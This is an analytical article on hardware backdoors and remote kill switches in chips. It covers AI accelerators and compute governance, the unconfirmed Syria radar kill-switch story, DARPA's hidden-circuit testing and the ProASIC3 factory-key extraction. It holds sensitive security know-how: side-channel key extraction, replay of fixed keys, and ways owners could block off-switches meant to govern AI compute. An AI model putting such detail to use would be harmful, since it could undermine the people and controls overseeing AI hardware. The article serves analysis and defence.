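# Hidden commands in chips and the remote disabling of AI processors

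## How a command could disable a chip

An AI processor, or accelerator, is a chip built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The buyer normally has full possession of the chip, keeping it in their own building and running their own software on it. Remote disabling means that someone else, perhaps the manufacturer or a foreign government, stops or weakens the chip from a distance. A kill switch is a mechanism that lets someone do this on purpose, whether or not the owner knows it exists.

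Governments that restrict exports of these chips could use such a mechanism to disable those that reach forbidden destinations. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports analysts' claim that banned Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total ended up in China. Buyers, meanwhile, worry that a foreign processor already contains an undisclosed switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible controls on chips, says remote disablement still needs research and development. It says the main objection would probably be political, since many states would not accept one party holding that power.

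### Instructions and the layers beneath them

A processor runs a program by fetching instructions from memory. Each instruction is a pattern of bits, and a circuit called the decoder splits the pattern into fields and activates the matching parts of the chip. In RISC-V, an open instruction set for which anyone may build a processor, the basic instructions are 32 bits long. Seven of those bits, the opcode, give the broad class of operation. Other fields identify the registers (small stores inside the processor) that hold the inputs and receive the result, and the rest select the exact operation. The instructions to add two registers and to subtract them share the opcode 0110011 and differ only in the second bit from the front.

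A chip's decoder determines whether a pattern of bits means "subtract" or something else, and designers of different chips make different choices. RISC-V has standard patterns, patterns reserved for future use, and custom patterns that each vendor may define. The opcode 0001011 is custom, so one company could wire it to a special multiplication while another gives it no function. A hidden "stop" instruction could use a pattern like that, and the same bits would do nothing useful on a chip without the matching circuit.

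The same undocumented instruction can behave differently on two versions of one chip. In x86.fr's *Investigating the HCF (Halt & Catch Fire) instruction on Motorola 6800*, a hands-on test of a processor from the 1970s, the undocumented byte 14 (in hexadecimal) combined two registers on a production chip but failed on an early prototype. The bytes 9D and DD made the processor stop running its program, run through memory addresses at high speed and ignore interrupts until a hard reset.

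Nvidia's GPUs vary in the same way. Their machine code can differ between generations and between product lines of one generation, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*. Software therefore often includes a second copy of its GPU code in PTX, an intermediate language that the driver translates for the GPU in use. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Compatibility Guide for CUDA Applications*, machine code for the 8.x series does not run on the 9.0 (Hopper) series, so without a PTX copy the launch fails. Anyone trying to disable Nvidia chips in general with one secret machine instruction would have to know which models contain it, and could not count on the next generation decoding it.

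Privilege levels add a further barrier, because a processor lets ordinary applications do less than the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Intel and AMD's x86 processors, the documented halt instruction works only at the kernel's level, and an application that tries to use it gets an error. A hidden function could bypass this restriction. In *CPU backdoors*, Luu describes the simplest design as an instruction that raises an ordinary program to the kernel's level or beyond, which would also break the isolation between virtual machines.

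When an instruction is too complicated for the decoder to handle directly, the processor looks up a list of internal steps, called microcode, in a small memory on the chip. On the Intel chips that Luu describes, the decoder handles instructions of up to four internal operations. The manufacturer can change what an existing instruction does on machines already in use by issuing a microcode patch, which the chip loads at start-up. Luu thinks a typical processor has a public key etched into it and accepts only patches that carry a matching signature. AMD's K7 and K8 processors lacked that protection, so an outsider could keep altering an update until it did what they wanted.

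Firmware is the low-level software, stored on or beside a chip, that starts and manages it. A data-centre GPU contains several small processors, each with its own firmware, and each stage of start-up checks the next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, reconstructs the order from an Nvidia engineer's forum post. Permanent code inside the GPU checks the firmware of a first internal processor, as does a separate controller on boards that have one. The chain then continues to two more processors. The root of trust is the part that all later checks depend on, and it usually holds fixed keys. Outsiders cannot follow the last handoff because it happens inside the hardware. Much of this firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, so the company has a routine way to put new low-level code on GPUs it sold long ago, but the owner has to install the driver.

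One-time fuses are tiny elements on the chip that each store one bit and can be permanently changed by an electrical pulse. Manufacturers use them to hold keys, switch off faulty sections, and record the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Debug ports, often of a type called JTAG, are hardware connections that engineers use to test and program a chip. In many designs, they give more control over the chip than any software running on it has, and manufacturers commonly lock them before sale. An unlocked port gives extensive control to someone with a cable or to a neighbouring chip on the same board, but it does not by itself provide remote access.

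### Five things that people call a backdoor

Strictly speaking, a backdoor is a deliberately built, undisclosed way to access or control a system. In everyday use, the word covers at least five situations, which differ in who intended the mechanism, whether the owner knows about it, and who controls it.

| Mechanism | Intent | Disclosure to the owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit | Someone in design or manufacture, possibly without the vendor's knowledge | None | Whoever planted it |
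| Undisclosed vendor feature | The vendor, often for testing or repair | None | The vendor, and anyone who discovers it |
| Design bug | Nobody | None until someone finds it | Whoever learns to exploit it |
| Disclosed remote control | The vendor | Yes | The vendor, the owner or both |
| Licence that runs out | The vendor or a regulator | Yes | Whoever issues renewals |

Planted circuits, or hardware trojans, are known mainly from researchers' experiments. The bytes that lock up the Motorola 6800 began as a design bug. Its engineers had left the decoding of unused patterns incomplete.

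*Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes three tests, all of which a mechanism must meet to count as a backdoor. It must subvert the purpose disclosed to the owner, run without the owner's consent, and be controlled by someone the owner has not been told about. Consent counts only if the owner can withdraw it. An update service that the owner switched on is therefore not a backdoor, even if a criminal breaks into it. Under the third test, a processor secretly built to stop working on a fixed date would also fall outside the definition if nobody could trigger or cancel the shutdown, even though the owner would still lose the use of the chip.

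Other definitions of a backdoor are based on privilege. *ROSA* (2025), which presents a tool for finding backdoors in software, describes them as hidden mechanisms that give undue privileges to people who know about them. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, also require that the mechanism give access to functions or information the user should not have. A command that only stops a chip gives no such access, so a kill switch can exist without a backdoor in this sense. A backdoor may also be useless as a kill switch, although someone who gains control at the kernel level can usually halt the machine.

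Intent is the hardest of the three criteria to establish. Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor intentional when the path from the trigger to the hidden function is explicit, as when a program compares the password with a fixed secret word. They call it deniable when the path runs through what looks like a programming error and there is some non-technical reason to suspect that the error was deliberate. Technical evidence alone cannot distinguish a deniable backdoor from an accident, so an investigator has to turn to other material, such as records of who changed the design and when. Laboratory work can show that a chip has an undocumented function and what it does, but often not why it is there.

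### The five requirements

Thomas and Francillon also divide a backdoor into four components: an input source, a trigger, a payload that the trigger sets off, and the resulting privileged state. A remote kill switch needs counterparts of the first three, here called reach, recognition and effect. It also needs persistence and resistance, because the owner still has the chip after it stops working and will try to revive it. Later sections check each case against these five requirements.

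The signal has to reach the chip. A GPU sits inside a server, usually behind the owner's network defences, so messages from outside pass through equipment and software that the owner runs. The sender may also need to know where the chip is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats location tracking as essential because authorities cannot inspect or shut down hardware they cannot find. If the trigger depends on a rare instruction, Luu points out, someone probably has to run a purpose-made program on the machine, since a web browser is unlikely to produce that instruction.

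Recognition means the chip accepts the command only from the right party. Luu's example is a trigger hidden in a floating-point instruction with two 80-bit inputs. It fires only when the inputs match a secret pair of values. There are 2^160 possible pairs, or about 1.5 × 10^48, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take more than 10^28 years. The secret pair protects well against accidental triggering and brute force, but only until its first use, because anyone who records the values can replay them against every chip with the same circuit.

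A digital signature is more secure. The chip holds a public key that can check a signed command but cannot create one, and a nonce, a number used once, ties each command to a single occasion. Some GPUs lack even a basic check of this kind. *FAARM* (2025) reports that on Arm's Mali GPUs, the host computer loads the firmware for the GPU's controller without verifying its integrity, so an attacker who controls the host's privileged software can replace the firmware with other code.

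The command must then halt, slow or damage the chip. Halting is the easiest to arrange, for instance by preventing the firmware from starting. An owner may mistake a slowdown for an ordinary fault, which suits a saboteur better than a regulator who wants the owner to notice. Physical damage is harder to design for, because the command must override the chip's protections against heat and voltage, or blow a fuse that the chip needs to work.

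Many effects do not last. The 6800 recovered after a reset. A microcode patch disappears when the power goes off and returns only if the start-up software reloads it. Altered firmware in permanent storage survives a restart, but the owner may be able to reinstall an earlier version, unless a fuse already marks that version as too old. A blown fuse is permanent, so reinstalling firmware cannot undo it, even if the command was a mistake.

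Resistance means that the owner cannot block or remove the mechanism, but the owner has the advantage of physically possessing the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that shutdown mechanisms able to withstand adversaries may be difficult to design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) observes that the longer chips stay in service, the longer adversaries have to look for a way around their security features. It says that short product lives reduce this problem somewhat, assuming about three years of use or a new generation every two years, with each generation fixing the vulnerabilities found in the last. Short product lives help least where export controls work, because buyers who cannot get newer chips have good reason to keep using and studying the old ones.

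### A GPU with no internet connection

A research institute might keep a GPU server in a closed hall with no link to any outside network. Suppose the manufacturer built a secret "off" command into the chip, and the chip correctly checks the command's signature and then blows an essential fuse. This design provides recognition, effect and persistence, but the manufacturer still could not disable the chip remotely, because no cable or radio would carry the command into the hall.

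The manufacturer could hide the command in the next driver instead, but somebody at the institute would have to carry that driver in and install it, and the institute can keep the old one for as long as its software still runs. A careful administrator would try a new driver on one machine first, lose one GPU, and probably not install it on the others. The command might also travel inside ordinary data, such as a particular pair of numbers in a file that the institute downloads elsewhere and brings in on a disk. The chip would then need a circuit to detect those numbers during calculations, and the sender would have to guess which file the institute will want. The chip also could not send out a fresh nonce for the manufacturer to sign, so it would need another defense against replayed commands.

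A timer inside the chip would avoid the problem of delivering a command, but the manufacturer would have to choose the shutdown date before the sale, without knowing who would own the chip by then, and could not cancel the shutdown. Designs such as the one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead let the chip work only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, an arrangement known as a deadman's switch. With such a switch, the institute's isolation would stop the GPU rather than protect it.

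## Unconfirmed reports of military kill switches, 2007 to 2011

Much of the public discussion of kill switches in chips goes back to an Israeli air raid on Syria. Just after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli F-15s and F-16s destroyed a building near the Euphrates. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre. The planes were not stealth aircraft, but Syria's large air-defence system, which had Russian-made radars, did not engage them.

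### The first explanations

Within weeks, the trade press had an explanation that did not involve altered chips. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cited American aerospace and retired military officials, who indicated that Israel had used something like Suter, a US system for attacking networks from the air. Suter's operators locate an enemy antenna precisely and beam data into it, which can include false targets. The officials said the operators could also take over as the network's administrators and point its sensors away from approaching aircraft.

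Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007) gave a fuller account that November in *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*. US intelligence analysts told them that the Israelis first attacked a single radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and precision bombs. Almost immediately, the entire Syrian radar system went off the air, and it stayed off during the raid. The analysts said the Israelis used some brute-force jamming, which drowns a receiver in noise, and also broke into the air-defence network from aircraft and through links between computers. Syria's defences were vulnerable to both jamming and intrusion because they were centralised and relied on dedicated radio links. A retired senior officer said Syria had kept the building so secret that it had assigned too few air defences to it.

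US analysts had data to work from because the United States was monitoring electronic emissions from Syria during the raid. Israeli officials also confirmed that they had network-attack capabilities in general. Pinchas Buchris, then director general of Israel's defence ministry, said of the technology, "I doubted this five years ago. But we did it." The details of the raid, however, came from unnamed people. Some of the US officials ABC News cited were also criticising the Pentagon for fielding such weapons too slowly, which gave them a reason to play up Israel's success. Later accounts add little independent support, because Airforce Technology took its details from Aviation Week, which published Fulghum and colleagues, and the Cyber Law Toolkit relies partly on Airforce Technology.

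Accounts also differ on what the Syrians saw. *'Cyber War' by Richard Clarke* (Clarke, 2010), an extract from a book that the former White House adviser on cyber security wrote with Robert Knake, reports that the radar screens kept working but showed an empty sky. This is hard to reconcile with the radar system going off the air, which its operators would surely have noticed. Clarke calls the method "a matter of some conjecture". Possibilities in the book include a drone sending data into a radar's receiver and an agent hiding a trapdoor in the Russian software. By contrast, the Belfer Center's *Richard Clarke on Cyber Threats* presents the hacking of Syria's air-defence software as fact.

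### How the chip story spread

In *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Adee (2008) traced the chip theory to military and technology bloggers. They speculated that off-the-shelf microprocessors in the Syrian radar contained a deliberate backdoor, and that someone had sent the chips a preprogrammed code that disrupted them and temporarily blocked the radar. Adee did not name the bloggers or cite anyone who had examined the radar.

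Adee also reported a different rumour, about France. An American defence contractor, speaking anonymously, said that a "European chip maker" had recently built a remotely accessible kill switch into its microprocessors. The contractor said French defence contractors had used the chips in military equipment so that they could disable the circuit if the equipment fell into hostile hands. Adee wrote that the magazine could not independently confirm this. Researchers and another contractor had discussed the account at a military conference in the summer of 2007, probably before the Syrian raid, so the French rumour seems to have a separate origin. The American contractor did not claim that any of these chips were in Syrian radars.

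The New York Times appears to have combined the two rumours. Markoff (2009), in *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, wrote that IEEE Spectrum had "last December" cited a European industry source on the possibility that Israel had used a built-in kill switch. But Adee's article had appeared in May 2008, and its anonymous source was American; only the chip maker was European. Unless Markoff meant a different article, he attributed the bloggers' theory about Syria to the source of the French story and got that source's nationality wrong.

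Markoff also had a new source, an American semiconductor executive who was the only person quoted in support of the chip theory to claim direct knowledge of the operation. The executive said that Americans had given the technology for disabling the radars to Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, informally but with the US government's knowledge. Markoff could not verify this, and American officials with clearance declined to discuss the attack. In the published account, the executive does not say that the technology was inside a chip, and the claim would fit an American network-attack system like Suter just as well. The claim also conflicts with what officials told Fulghum and colleagues, that the US had only given advice on possible targets' weaknesses.

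A year later, *Not the First Cyberweapon* (Markoff, 2010) repeated the passage about IEEE Spectrum almost word for word, including "last December", but called the mechanism a "software kill switch" and added no evidence. Pacific Standard's *Building Backdoors Into Computer Chips* also added no evidence, but it merged the two rumours by attributing the bloggers' speculation to IEEE Spectrum itself and moving the Syrian backdoor into "European computer chips".

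Wired's *Pentagon's 'Kill Switch'* (2008) noted that the kill switch reports resembled a story from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a virus smuggled into Iraq inside a printer supposedly disabled the country's air defences. Smith had already rejected the Gulf War story in *One printer, one virus, one disabled Iraqi air defence* (2003) and asked why journalists kept reporting it.

Markoff's 2009 article contains a more plausible precedent, though its source is also anonymous. A former federal prosecutor said that in the early 1980s the US Justice Department and an intelligence agency modified a Digital Equipment Corporation computer on its way to Russia through Canada, so that it would work erratically and the Americans could disable it remotely. Tampering with one computer bound for a known buyer is much easier than altering a mass-market chip that may never reach the intended radar.

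### Getting a code into a radar

Reach is the hardest of the five requirements for the chip theory to meet. A radar is easier to reach than a GPU server in a sealed hall, because it has to accept signals from outside. It sends out radio pulses, receives the echoes, converts them into numbers and computes where the target is. Clarke therefore calls radar "inherently an open computer door". An aircraft could transmit a pattern on the radar's frequency, the receiver would convert it into numbers, and a hidden circuit in the processor could detect them.

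The sender would need detailed knowledge of that radar, since its filters and converters determine which bits reach the processor. The saboteur would also need to get the altered chips into the radar. If the radar uses off-the-shelf parts, this means either altering many chips without knowing who will buy them or intercepting the ones meant for it.

The code could instead have arrived over the air-defence network, but an attacker who had broken into that network could probably feed it false data or shut parts of it down without a special chip. The evidence for a network intrusion, though weak, therefore makes the chip theory less necessary to explain what happened.

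Recognizing the command is easier. IEEE Spectrum described a hidden circuit of about 1,000 transistors that responds only to one 512-bit sequence. Neither chance nor systematic testing would find that sequence, as with the secret pair of values in Luu's example. However, if the circuit requires an exact match, a long code is less likely to get through over a noisy radio path. If each bit had a 1 per cent chance of arriving wrong, only about one transmission in 170 would arrive intact (0.99^512 ≈ 0.006). An aircraft could repeat the code until one transmission succeeded.

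What a hidden function would have had to do depends on which account of the raid is right. A chip that stopped working could explain a radar going off the air. To produce the empty sky Clarke described, the function would have to keep the radar running while removing the Israeli aircraft from the picture, which is far more complicated than a stop command. The chip theory also doesn't easily explain the scale of the failure. The analysts cited by Fulghum and colleagues said the whole system went down after an attack on one site. To cause that with chips, the attackers would have had to trigger them in every radar or in a central computer that all the radars needed. The failure of a centralised network is a simpler explanation.

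Israel needed the radars out of action only during the raid, so persistence and resistance mattered little. Jamming can do that too. Afterwards, the Syrians still had the radars and could look for the cause. CBS News relayed a Kuwaiti newspaper's report that Russian experts were studying the failure. None of these accounts mentions anyone finding an altered chip.

### Specialists' doubts and official secrecy

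In 2011, while NATO countries were considering whether to arm Libya's rebels, the news agency AFP asked specialists about putting kill switches in the weapons. De Luce (2011) reported in *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* that David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency and other specialists saw no evidence that the US or other countries used remote kill switches in non-nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, American nuclear weapons have had permissive action links, which prevent an unauthorised launch.

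The specialists thought that a remote switch would be costly and complicated to design, and that few defence companies would want such a weak point in their products. Lindahl called adding one to anti-tank missiles for the rebels "incredibly risky", because an adversary might eventually capture a missile and work out its design. James Lewis, a former US official, thought fears of sabotaged foreign chips might be overstated. He said sabotage was a real concern for weapon designers but "harder to do than it looks".

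Their doubts are reasonable, but a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against a secret programme. Every party that could settle the Syrian case also has a reason to keep quiet. By confirming the story, Israel would reveal a method it might want to use again. Its defence officials acknowledged the raid within a month, but the government did not formally claim responsibility until March 2018. When members of an Israeli electronic-warfare unit spoke to the press in 2010, UPI (2010) still wrote only that Israel had "reportedly" used electronic warfare against Syria's air defences. Syria would have to explain how its expensive defences failed. Russia had built them and, according to Clarke, was about to sell a similar system to Iran. A chip maker that admitted to a hidden switch would risk losing its customers.

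A denial would not be strong evidence either, because the rumour itself is useful. An enemy that distrusts its own radars may waste time replacing good equipment. Lindahl remarked that it would make sense for Israel to use a kill switch if it had one, and to spread the story even if it did not.

Official warnings also lacked public detail. Cohen (2007), testifying to Congress for the Institute for Defense Analyses, said its studies had found plausible instances of real threats to chip integrity, but withheld the details because the session was public. Melissa Hathaway, who wrote a White House review that referred to "unambiguous, deliberate subversions" of computer hardware, also declined to give Markoff specifics. Outsiders cannot tell whether these officials had seen a working kill switch, counterfeit parts or something else. In 2025, the experts interviewed for *Kill switches*, an article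 in the Eindhoven University magazine Cursor, still hesitated to estimate how many such switches exist.

### The Pentagon's search for hidden circuits

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was working on the problem before the raid. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that adversaries could use backdoors in chips to disrupt military systems at critical times. It said neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip. Chip production was moving abroad, and the military had little influence over it because its share of the chip market had fallen from 7 per cent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 per cent.

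The Pentagon already had a Trusted Foundry programme, which bought chips from approved American factories. But Markoff reported that by 2009, secure facilities run by American companies made only about 2 per cent of the more than $3.5 billion worth of chips the military used each year. DARPA's Trust in Integrated Circuits programme therefore looked for ways to check chips from factories the military did not control. Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, presented the problem six months before the Syrian raid and assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry, plenty of skilled people and patience.

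Ordinary testing checks that a chip does what its designers intended. Dean Collins, the DARPA official in charge, said in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) that the difficulty is finding out whether it can also do something else. An extra 1,000 transistors would probably go unnoticed among a billion, and might activate only at a set time or after a particular event. Specialist companies could take a chip apart and identify everything in it, but this could take six months. DARPA wanted a much faster method that would give the officials who buy chips a number showing how far to trust each one.

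That number came from the chance of detecting a real change and the chance of flagging a good part as bad. Collins's slides illustrate the trade-off with a chip of a million transistors, two of them rogue. A test of individual transistors finds one of the two and wrongly flags four good ones. A test of whole functional blocks finds a faulty adder, a circuit of 2,048 transistors, and so catches both rogue transistors but also flags 2,046 good ones. DARPA's *TRUST* aims to detect any change to the chip, so investigators do not have to guess what a malicious circuit would look like. Over the programme's three one-year phases, the number of transistors to examine rose, the time allowed fell and the limits on errors became stricter.

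DARPA set the work up as a contest. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute made the test chips, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory devised the malicious changes, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to score the results. In January 2008, the contractors Raytheon, Luna Innovations and Xradia each received four identical versions of a chip containing unspecified malicious circuits, and had until the end of May to find as many of the circuits as they could.

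DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) divides the problem into three tasks. One is to check custom chip designs for hidden functions, which could come from foreign design software or from ready-made blocks bought from other companies. Another is to check chips made in an untrusted factory, by X-raying them or removing their layers one at a time and comparing the result with the original design.

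The remaining task concerns field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase by loading a file called a bitstream. FPGAs were the dominant type of chip in modern weapons, and almost all of them came from factories outside the US. DARPA had no way to check a loaded bitstream without relying on the vendor's own tools. It also warned that FPGAs may contain "private" functions that vendors do not reveal to ordinary users. In 2012, researchers published a concrete example from their examination of a military-grade FPGA.

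## The hidden access key in a military-grade chip

The chip was the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the Californian company Actel launched in 2005. Microsemi bought Actel in 2010 and was still selling the chip two years later, when *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported undocumented commands on its debug port and a secret key that unlocked them. Sergei Skorobogatov worked at the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods at Quo Vadis Labs, the London company that owned their measuring technique. They called their discovery the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip. Microsemi denied designing any way around its customers' security, and some specialists thought the commands were only a leftover test feature. Much of the press blamed China.

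### What the documented keys protect

The configuration file that a customer loads into an FPGA contains the customer's circuit design. Many FPGAs read this file from a separate memory every time they start, so a rival can copy it as it loads. The ProASIC3 stores its configuration in flash memory on the chip, so there is no external file to steal. On the A3P250, the model the researchers tested, the configuration has 1,913,600 bits.

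A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) pointed out that if an anti-aircraft missile lands unexploded in enemy territory and the enemy can read the configuration of its FPGA, the enemy also gets the guidance algorithms.

Actel promised that nobody could read a configuration back out of the chip, even if the customer turned on no security settings. A user could erase the chip, write a configuration, or send one in to check whether it matched the one already there. Customers could add further protection. A key for AES, a standard encryption method, let the chip decrypt updates sent over a public network. The Passkey stopped anyone without it from writing to the chip or checking its contents. The Permanent Lock ended all reprogramming, so a customer who later found a mistake in the design would have to replace the chip.

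### Finding the hidden commands

The debug port uses two registers, one for a command and one for its data. Actel did not publish the commands for the ProASIC3, but its free design software produces programming files in a readable language, with meaningful names for procedures and variables. The researchers generated files for different tasks and worked out the ordinary commands from them.

The researchers then put a chip in a test socket and tried every command they could send. A command that the chip does not use connects to a data register only one bit long, so a longer register meant the command did something. Many commands missing from the programming files had longer registers. Some of these registers held values that the researchers could not change. These values were copied from a small memory with eight rows, and Actel's software read only one of them. The values differed from chip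 to chip, which suggested that the factory had written them and then locked the memory.

One of the unknown functions required a 128-bit key, too long to find by trying every possibility.

### Extracting the key from the power supply

A chip draws slightly different amounts of current depending on the bits it processes. The researchers put a 20-ohm resistor in the line that powers the chip's core and measured the voltage across it while the chip checked a key. If a partly correct guess changes the current in a recognisable way, an attacker can find the key piece by piece.

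The usual method, differential power analysis, records many power traces with an oscilloscope and compares them. The ProASIC3 resisted it well. In a single trace, the noise had more than 100 times the power of the useful signal, and averaging 4,096 traces to bring out the signal took a couple of minutes. The circuits that checked the Passkey and the hidden key also had an unstable clock and leaked very little. After two weeks with ordinary equipment, the researchers had not recovered a single bit of the Passkey.

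Their own method, pipeline emission analysis, does most of its signal processing in custom analogue electronics before converting the signal into numbers. The circuit delays the chip's response to one input and compares it with the response to the next, which leaves only the difference. It analyses a frequency band 20 kHz wide, compared with 200 MHz for the oscilloscope. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so a band 10,000 times narrower lets in about a hundredth of the noise.

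With this equipment, extracting the hidden key took about a day. In their conference slides, Skorobogatov and Woods give the time as 32 hours, using components that cost less than $100, and estimate that an ordinary set-up would take 2,000 years. The AES key was less well protected and took 0.01 seconds. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that extracting the AES key took about an hour with conventional equipment costing $50,000 to $100,000.

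The 2,000 years is an extrapolation. The researchers estimated that their oscilloscope would show a difference only when at least 32 consecutive bits of a guess were right, and that each measurement needed about 15 seconds of averaging. Trying all 2^32 combinations would take 6.4 × 10^10 seconds, or just over 2,000 years. Other attacks were much faster. Using the AES key and 50 sample chips, the researchers extracted a complete configuration in a week without the hidden key.

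The researchers also had a financial interest in the technique, since Quo Vadis Labs held the patent and they had asked government bodies for more funding to develop it. Microsemi did not have the researchers' equipment and so could not confirm that the extraction worked, according to Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*. The researchers answered that anyone could read the patent.

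### What the key opened

The key opened a factory test and debug mode. Many of the registers that the researchers had been unable to change became writable, and so did the locked memory. The researchers still had to work out what the individual bits in the control registers did and undo a layer of scrambling before they could read the customer's design. They then read back the configuration, which Actel had said was impossible.

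They could also rewrite secure memory areas. According to Skorobogatov's log of the work, the University of Cambridge's *Research project*, someone with the factory key could replace it with their own. Erasing a chip did not fully protect the design. The researchers used the hidden registers to adjust the chip's voltage threshold between a 0 and a 1, and recovered the configuration from faint traces in an erased chip.

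The evidence for disabling a chip is less direct. The researchers wrote in an earlier letter to government bodies that anyone with the key could "disable the chip or reprogram it at will". Their paper describes no test on a working product, but someone who can rewrite a configuration can also replace it with one that does nothing. They also warned that a malicious configuration could drive enough current through the chip to burn it out, but did not report trying this.

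Skorobogatov (2014), in *Security, Reliability and Backdoors*, lists eight chip families that share the same factory master key and calls this a "big security mistake". An attacker could buy one chip, extract the key in a day or two, and then use it on any chip in those families.

### A test feature or a backdoor?

Microsemi replied on 31 May 2012, three days after a draft of the paper became public. In a statement carried by eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said that it disabled the test facility in every chip it shipped, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, nobody could enter the facility without that customer's passcode. It said there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", and that customers could choose a higher security setting that blocked all passcode access.

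The researchers disputed most of this in a response that Schneier on Security quotes. They said the passcode protected the hidden functions only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which Actel had not told customers about. Their technique could extract the passcode in any case. They also said the Permanent Lock was vulnerable to fault attacks, which disturb a chip to cause an error in a security check, but their paper gives no details. SecurityWeek asked what kind of device they had tested if Microsemi really disabled the facility before shipping.

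According to Skorobogatov's log, Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the researchers by September and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface. This is only one side's account of a private discussion, but it fits Microsemi's public statement, which did not deny that a test facility existed.

The security researcher Robert Graham had favoured a similar explanation from the start. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), he wrote that designers assemble chips from ready-made blocks, often including one for debugging, and that changing a finished design is expensive. A manufacturer may therefore leave the debugging block in place and protect its more dangerous commands with a key. He thought Actel probably knew about the function and regarded it as a debugging aid. An engineer who used the chips commented that Graham had wrongly described the ProASIC3 as loading its configuration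 from a file at start-up, and that some of the documentation did explain a second key.

Four days later, in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), Graham also criticised Microsemi for ignoring the central finding in its reply. The researchers could read back a configuration, even though the company had assured customers that no such function existed.

The access can be both a test feature and a backdoor. The researchers found the names of the relevant security fuses in template files of Actel's own design software. This is good evidence that Actel built the access deliberately, but it does little to show why. Diagnosing failed chips is an ordinary reason for a company to want such access.

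Skorobogatov and Woods used a dictionary definition of a backdoor as an undocumented way to get access to a system or its data, regardless of motive. They applied the word only to the access that exposed a customer's design, not to every hidden test command. That access also seems to meet Zdziarski's three tests, because it defeated a protection that Actel advertised, customers had not agreed to it, and Actel had a key that most customers did not know about. If some documents did mention a second key, the key was less secret, but the promise about reading back the configuration was still false.

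### The accusation against China

The China story grew out of a letter the researchers sent to government bodies in 2011. The letter opened with British officials' fears of Chinese cyber attacks and described an American military chip, "manufactured in China", with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". On 28 May 2012, someone posted a link to the researchers' old drafts on Reddit, and reports spread that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors in American chips. In ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, Skorobogatov said that the Reddit poster had made up the Chinese involvement and that Actel had inserted the backdoor. The paper also attributes the access to Actel. Still, the letter was easy to misread, and Graham held the researchers responsible for the misunderstanding.

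Even the claim that the chip was made in mainland China is doubtful. Actel, based in Mountain View, California, designed it. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC (2006) announced that Actel's Igloo family used its 0.13-micron process. Igloo is based on the ProASIC3 design, which has the same feature size. A reader of Schneier on Security named UMC as the maker of the ProASIC3 and said UMC's factories were in Taiwan, Singapore and Japan. This evidence is indirect, but it points to Taiwan rather than mainland China.

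The traces in Actel's software are evidence against sabotage by a factory. A foundry that secretly added a circuit would have had no obvious way to put matching names into its customer's design tools. Graham also thought it highly improbable that a factory had added such a complex function, though a factory might be able to re-enable something the designers had disabled.

The researchers tested an industrial-grade chip, not a military-grade one, because the military parts were not on public sale. According to Skorobogatov's log, all grades use the same silicon and differ only in testing and approval. Actel launched the family as the world's cheapest FPGA, at $1.50, for consumer, automotive and other price-sensitive products (Actel, 2005). But Skorobogatov told ZDNet that Actel aimed 70 per cent of its sales at military customers.

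### Using the key from a distance

Whether a remote attacker can reach the debug port depends on how the product's designers wired the circuit board. In comments on Schneier on Security, one hardware engineer said that products in the field usually leave the port unconnected, while another reported always wiring it to the board's microcontroller so that the FPGA could receive updates over a network without anyone opening the case. Skorobogatov wrote in 2012 that many systems had a network connection to the port, but in the 2014 talk he said that test interfaces usually had none.

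Microsemi's documentation describes the arrangement an attacker would need, in which a microcontroller receives an encrypted update over the internet and then programs the FPGA. An attacker who took over that microcontroller could use it to send the hidden commands if it controlled the debug port. Skorobogatov and Woods warned that a worm could search for such connections and attack many systems at once, but they did not demonstrate a remote attack. The attacker would also need a way into each product's microcontroller, which the factory key does not provide.

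The chip reliably recognises the right key, but the key is fixed and shared, with no nonce. If it had been used as a kill switch, Actel would have had sole control only until an outsider extracted the key.

Restoring power does not bring back an erased configuration, because the flash memory keeps its new contents. An owner with the original file could reload it, unless the attacker had also changed the keys that control writing. A burnt-out chip would need replacing.

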